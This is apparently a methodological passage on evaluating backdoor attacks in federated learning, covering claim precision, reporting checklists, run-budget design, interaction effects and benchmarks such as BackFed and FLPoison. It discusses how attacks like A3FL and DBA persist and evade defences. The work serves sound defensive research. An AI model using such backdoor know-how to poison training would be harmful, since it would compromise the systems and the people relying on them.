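An evaluation should start with a claim precise enough to be shown false. One such claim is that, with five of 100 clients compromised, ten clients selected at random per round and a 200-round attack window, A3FL's backdoor stays above a 50% ASR for at least 50 rounds longer than a fixed patch's. "A3FL is more durable than a fixed patch" is too vague to test.

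An evaluator usually needs a few trial runs, on a seed excluded from the results, before fixing the settings. After their trial runs, Lian and colleagues fixed the settings in a configuration file and hashed it. A hash is a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. If the evaluator publishes the hash before the main runs, readers can later check that the settings stayed the same.

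The table gives the minimum to report at each step and a claim that the results can't support without it.

| Step | Minimum report | Claim that fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| State the claim | The comparison, main measure and threshold, with the date of any later change | "We predicted this result" |
| Fix the deployment and attacker | Total and compromised clients, the attacker's access and knowledge, and whether training continues | "Real systems face this risk" |
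| Choose participation | The selection rule, and the number of malicious updates averaged in each round of each run | "A small share of clients is enough" |
| Choose windows and follow-up | The first and last attack rounds, the last malicious update, and the length of the follow-up | "The backdoor lasts longer" |
| Tune honest clients | Training settings and how the evaluator chose them, the server's learning rate and weights, the data split, and accuracy without an attack | "The attack beats a well-trained system" |
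| Match budgets | Each attack's clients, updates, poisoned samples, weight, trigger pixels, computing time and tuning trials | "The method is better" |
| Check the code and baseline | The trigger's success on a clean model, the test images counted, and the code version | "Poisoning caused the success" |
| Run paired seeds | The result for each seed, and every failed or missing run | "The difference is reliable" |
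| Report curves and summaries | ASR and clean accuracy by round, the rule behind each summary, and lifespans cut off by the end of the run | "The attack is strong and hard to notice" |
| Test defences, if the claim involves them | Malicious updates accepted, honest updates rejected, and results for attackers who know the defence | "The attack evades the defence" or "The defence works" |

An evaluation that leaves out one of these items is usually still useful, but it supports a narrower claim. For example, a paper that doesn't report participation can still show that a backdoor is possible, but readers can't tell how much access the attacker needed.

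### Where published guidance agrees and conflicts

The checklist from Lian and colleagues is for attacks that use several clients, though most of it applies more widely. It has six requirements:

- Compare a split or coordinated attack with the complete trigger, using the same attackers and the same layout, and state which resources match.
- Report the ASR for single pieces of the trigger and for combinations of pieces.
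- State where the pieces are and how long the attackers train locally.
- Report actual participation in each round, and keep training after the last malicious update.
- Include strong single-client attacks and give paired results for each seed.
- Test defences on pieces as well as the whole trigger. If a defence inspects individual updates, also test it against attackers who shrink each update while keeping their sum the same.

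They also ask for clean accuracy at every point where a paper reports the ASR.

Chen and colleagues focus more on which conditions to simulate: random client selection, a small fraction of compromised clients, uneven data, slow devices and unreliable connections. They want attacks tested on images, text and tabular records, and they want papers to report effectiveness, stability and damage to the ordinary task together. They advise operators to repeat the measurement with their own clients, selection policy and limits on lost accuracy before acting on a published success rate. Operators should also watch for unexplained swings or drops in accuracy during training.

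Vuillod and colleagues ask evaluators to state how long training and the attacker's access last, and to use longer attack windows.

All three groups consider a single final ASR insufficient. Chen and colleagues want to restrict the attacker, while Vuillod and colleagues want to give the attacker more time. An evaluation can usually do both, because the restrictions mostly concern how many clients the attacker controls and how often the server selects them, not how many rounds the attacker has. For example, it could give the attacker a 200-round window, with five of 100 clients compromised and clients selected at random. The two recommendations conflict only when an operator would remove the attackers before the window ends, because a long window would then misstate the risk.

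The groups also disagree about what makes an attack durable. Chen and colleagues treat a stable ASR over the last tenth of training as a sign of durability. Lian and colleagues would call this exposure, not persistence, if the attackers are still active during that period. A results table should report exposure and persistence in separately named columns.

Chen and colleagues also differ from the checklist on forced participation. They want attack papers to stop assuming it by default, whereas the checklist allows any participation scheme if the paper reports which clients took part. The stricter rule suits federated training on phones, but not training in a consortium whose members all join every round.

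Researchers can't follow all the advice on honest training in one run. Lachnit and Karame encourage researchers to test new attacks against their recommended settings. Chen and colleagues ask for a common set of realistic configurations, but their own configuration for CIFAR-10 uses half as many local epochs as Lachnit and Karame's and a fifteenth of the learning rate. Researchers can avoid choosing between them by running one set of settings tuned for accuracy and another tuned for robustness, but this doubles the number of runs.

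### How many runs the design needs

Suppose an evaluator wants to compare the fixed patch, Neurotoxin, DBA and A3FL on a pretrained image model. The plan includes random and forced participation, windows of 30, 100 and 200 rounds, and two training configurations, full fine-tuning and LoRA at rank 2. With five seeds, testing every combination takes

$$4 \times 2 \times 3 \times 2 \times 5 = 240 \text{ runs}$$

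A cheaper plan starts from a default, here random participation, a 30-round window and full fine-tuning, and changes one factor at a time. Each attack then needs the default, one other participation scheme, two other windows and one other training configuration:

$$4 \times (1 + 1 + 2 + 1) \times 5 = 100 \text{ runs}$$

The smaller plan needs fewer runs because it skips seven of the 12 combinations of settings. Each of those seven differs from the default in at least two ways, so the plan can measure the effect of a longer window under full fine-tuning and the effect of LoRA with a short window, but not the effect of changing both together.

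This is the combination that mattered in the experiments of Vuillod and colleagues, where a low LoRA rank shortened the backdoor's lifespan after a short attack and prolonged it after a long one. The table reuses the invented numbers from the earlier explanation of that reversal to show how large the error could be. Lifespans are in rounds, and the slow model represents low-rank LoRA.

| | 30-round window | 200-round window |
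|---|---|---|
| Fast model | 380 | 511 |
| Slow model | 160 | 1,020 |

From the default in the top left, lengthening the window adds 131 rounds and slowing the model subtracts 220. If the two effects simply added up, changing both would give

$$380 + 131 - 220 = 291 \text{ rounds}$$

The actual figure is 1,020. The difference of 729 rounds is the interaction, the part of the result that neither change produces alone. An evaluator using the smaller plan would miss it and would probably recommend the slow model.

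Choosing a different default wouldn't solve the problem. An evaluator who starts from the fast model with a 200-round window and uses the same arithmetic would predict 889 rounds for the slow model after a short attack, but the actual figure is 160. The evaluator would then make the opposite recommendation, which would be wrong for an operator who removes attackers quickly.

The full design also gets more information from each run. For each attack, it compares random with forced participation in six pairs of settings. With five seeds, that gives 30 pairs of runs, while the smaller plan gives only five. The 30 pairs reuse the same seeds, so they provide less information than 30 independent pairs would, but they show whether the effect of participation holds across windows and training configurations.

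Tuning one setting at a time has the same weakness. Lachnit and Karame tuned their attackers' settings both separately and jointly, and the two searches often produced similar results. But against FoolsGold, with honest clients using the recommended settings, A3FL reached an average ASR during the attack of 52.5% with separate tuning and 72.8% with joint tuning, so separate tuning alone would have underestimated the attack by about 20 points.

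A joint search doesn't have to try every combination of settings. Lachnit and Karame considered 24 combinations of the honest clients' settings for each pairing of attack and defence. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best settings found so far, gave nearly the same answer as testing all 24, with about half the computation.

### Which combinations to keep

An evaluator who can't do all 240 runs can still choose deliberately which combinations to skip. Settings that affect how quickly the model learns or forgets the backdoor belong together in a full grid. These include the attack window, LoRA rank, honest learning rate and server learning rate. The evaluator can leave out combinations that can't occur in the deployment, such as the same phones attacking in every round.

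In this example, the strongest case is for crossing the three windows with the two training configurations under random participation, then testing forced participation only at the default:

| Design | Settings per attack | Runs | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination | 12 | 240 | None among the chosen settings |
| Windows crossed with training; forced participation at the default only | 7 | 140 | Whether the effect of forced participation depends on the other two |
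| One factor at a time | 5 | 100 | All combined effects |

If the evaluator doesn't know which settings interact, a pilot can help find out. Testing only the shortest and longest windows leaves eight combinations, so four attacks with one trial seed need 32 runs. If the ranking of the attacks changes a lot between two of these combinations, that is a reason to add the settings around them. Small changes are weak evidence with a single seed, and a pilot that finds no interaction doesn't rule out a smaller one.

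The evaluator should run all four attacks in every setting they keep. Testing A3FL with long windows and DBA only with short ones would save runs, but it would reintroduce the unequal comparisons that the protocol is meant to prevent. The evaluator should also keep all five seeds, because five is already few for attacks that either succeed or fail outright.

The budget has to cover controls and tuning as well as the main runs. The full design needs a never-poisoned control for each combination of participation scheme, training configuration and seed, which adds 20 runs. Each control can serve all the attacks and windows if it lasts as long as the longest run and the attacks use the same compromised clients. Tuning adds another 24 runs if three values for the attackers' local epochs are tried on one trial seed for each combination of attack and training configuration. The total is then 284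 runs, not counting tests of defences.

### What a standard benchmark settles

A shared benchmark means that research groups don't each have to design all this themselves. Readers can directly compare results from papers that use the same clients, data, schedule and measures, and an error in the shared code needs fixing only once. Three benchmarks cover backdoors in federated learning with a central server, and they standardise different things.

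BackFed, by Dao and colleagues, specifies the attack schedule in the most detail. Its main image tests set the compromised fraction at 10%, select attackers at random, and fix the start of the attack and the lengths of the attack window and follow-up period. The benchmark also defines the measures, including lifespan. Users can still change how the server selects attackers, how often attackers poison and whether slow clients miss a deadline, so two papers could both use BackFed and report very different attacks.

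The same percentage of malicious clients can mean very different numbers of them. In BackFed, 10% is ten clients on CIFAR-10 but about 66,000 on Sentiment140, a collection of tweets divided among 660,120 users. The expected number of malicious updates per round also rises from one to five, although their share of the average stays at a tenth.

TFLlib, the framework that Chen and colleagues built for their experiments, is more specific about the deployment, with rules for uneven data, slow devices and lost connections. Unlike BackFed, it includes tabular records, but it does not measure how long a backdoor lasts or specify the attack settings missing from their appendix, such as the trigger and the share of poisoned samples.

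Zhang, Liu and colleagues used the FLPoison benchmark to compare untargeted poisoning and backdoor attacks against the same large set of defences. Its score is averaged over those defences, which is convenient for a broad ranking but hides which defence an attack beats. Dao and colleagues criticise FLPoison for training simulated clients one after another and for being difficult to extend. They designed BackFed to improve on both, and found that it cut running time more than sevenfold on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients per round. That difference could determine whether an evaluator planning 284 runs can complete them all.

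Results from different benchmarks, including ASRs, aren't interchangeable even when the set-ups look alike. BackFed and TFLlib both use CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 network and ten of 100 clients per round. But BackFed trains the model for 2,000 clean rounds before the attack begins, while TFLlib's whole run lasts 2,000 rounds. They also use different Dirichlet parameters, 0.5 and 0.9.

The greater danger is that researchers will tune their methods to whatever the benchmark fixes. Chen and colleagues warn that attacks that fail in deployment and defences that only appear to work could score well on a benchmark poorly matched to practice. For example, fixing DBA's usual trigger layout would make results comparable but the test too easy, because Lian and colleagues found that splitting the trigger doesn't help the attacker with that layout.

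Researchers can reduce the risk by tuning attacks in some settings and testing them in others. They might tune an attack on CIFAR-10 with a 100-round window, freeze its hyperparameters, and then test it on traffic signs with windows of 30 and 300 rounds. They should also report how well the ranking carries over, for instance by counting the pairs of attacks that keep the same order in every setting. Four attacks form six pairs, and if only two of those keep their order, an overall ranking would be misleading.

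A benchmark result is most useful as a common point of comparison, alongside tests designed for the paper's own claim. The paper should name the benchmark's version and publish the full configuration, including every default it changed.

### Judging a published claim

A reader can check most claims about a backdoor attack without running any code:

1. Write the claim out with its conditions: the deployment, the attacker, the rival attack and the measure. If one is missing, look for it in the appendix and the code.
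2. Calculate how many malicious updates each attack sends and what share of the average they have. A large gap may explain the result without any difference in method.
3. Check that the rival attack had the same access, computing time and chance to tune, and that the comparison includes a plain fixed patch.
4. Find the trigger's success rate on a clean model, and check that the ASR excludes images from the target class.
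5. Note when the attack stopped and how long honest training continued. Treat a lifespan as long as the follow-up period as a minimum.
6. Compare the difference between the attacks with the variation between seeds. If there was only one run, don't rely on a small difference.
7. Think of the one change most likely to reverse the ranking, and see whether the paper tested it. For a claim about durability, this is usually the length of the attack window. For a claim about a defence, it is often the attack schedule.

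The second step is enough to find the problem with the original claim that DBA outlasts an ordinary backdoor, because DBA used four injections and the ordinary backdoor used one.
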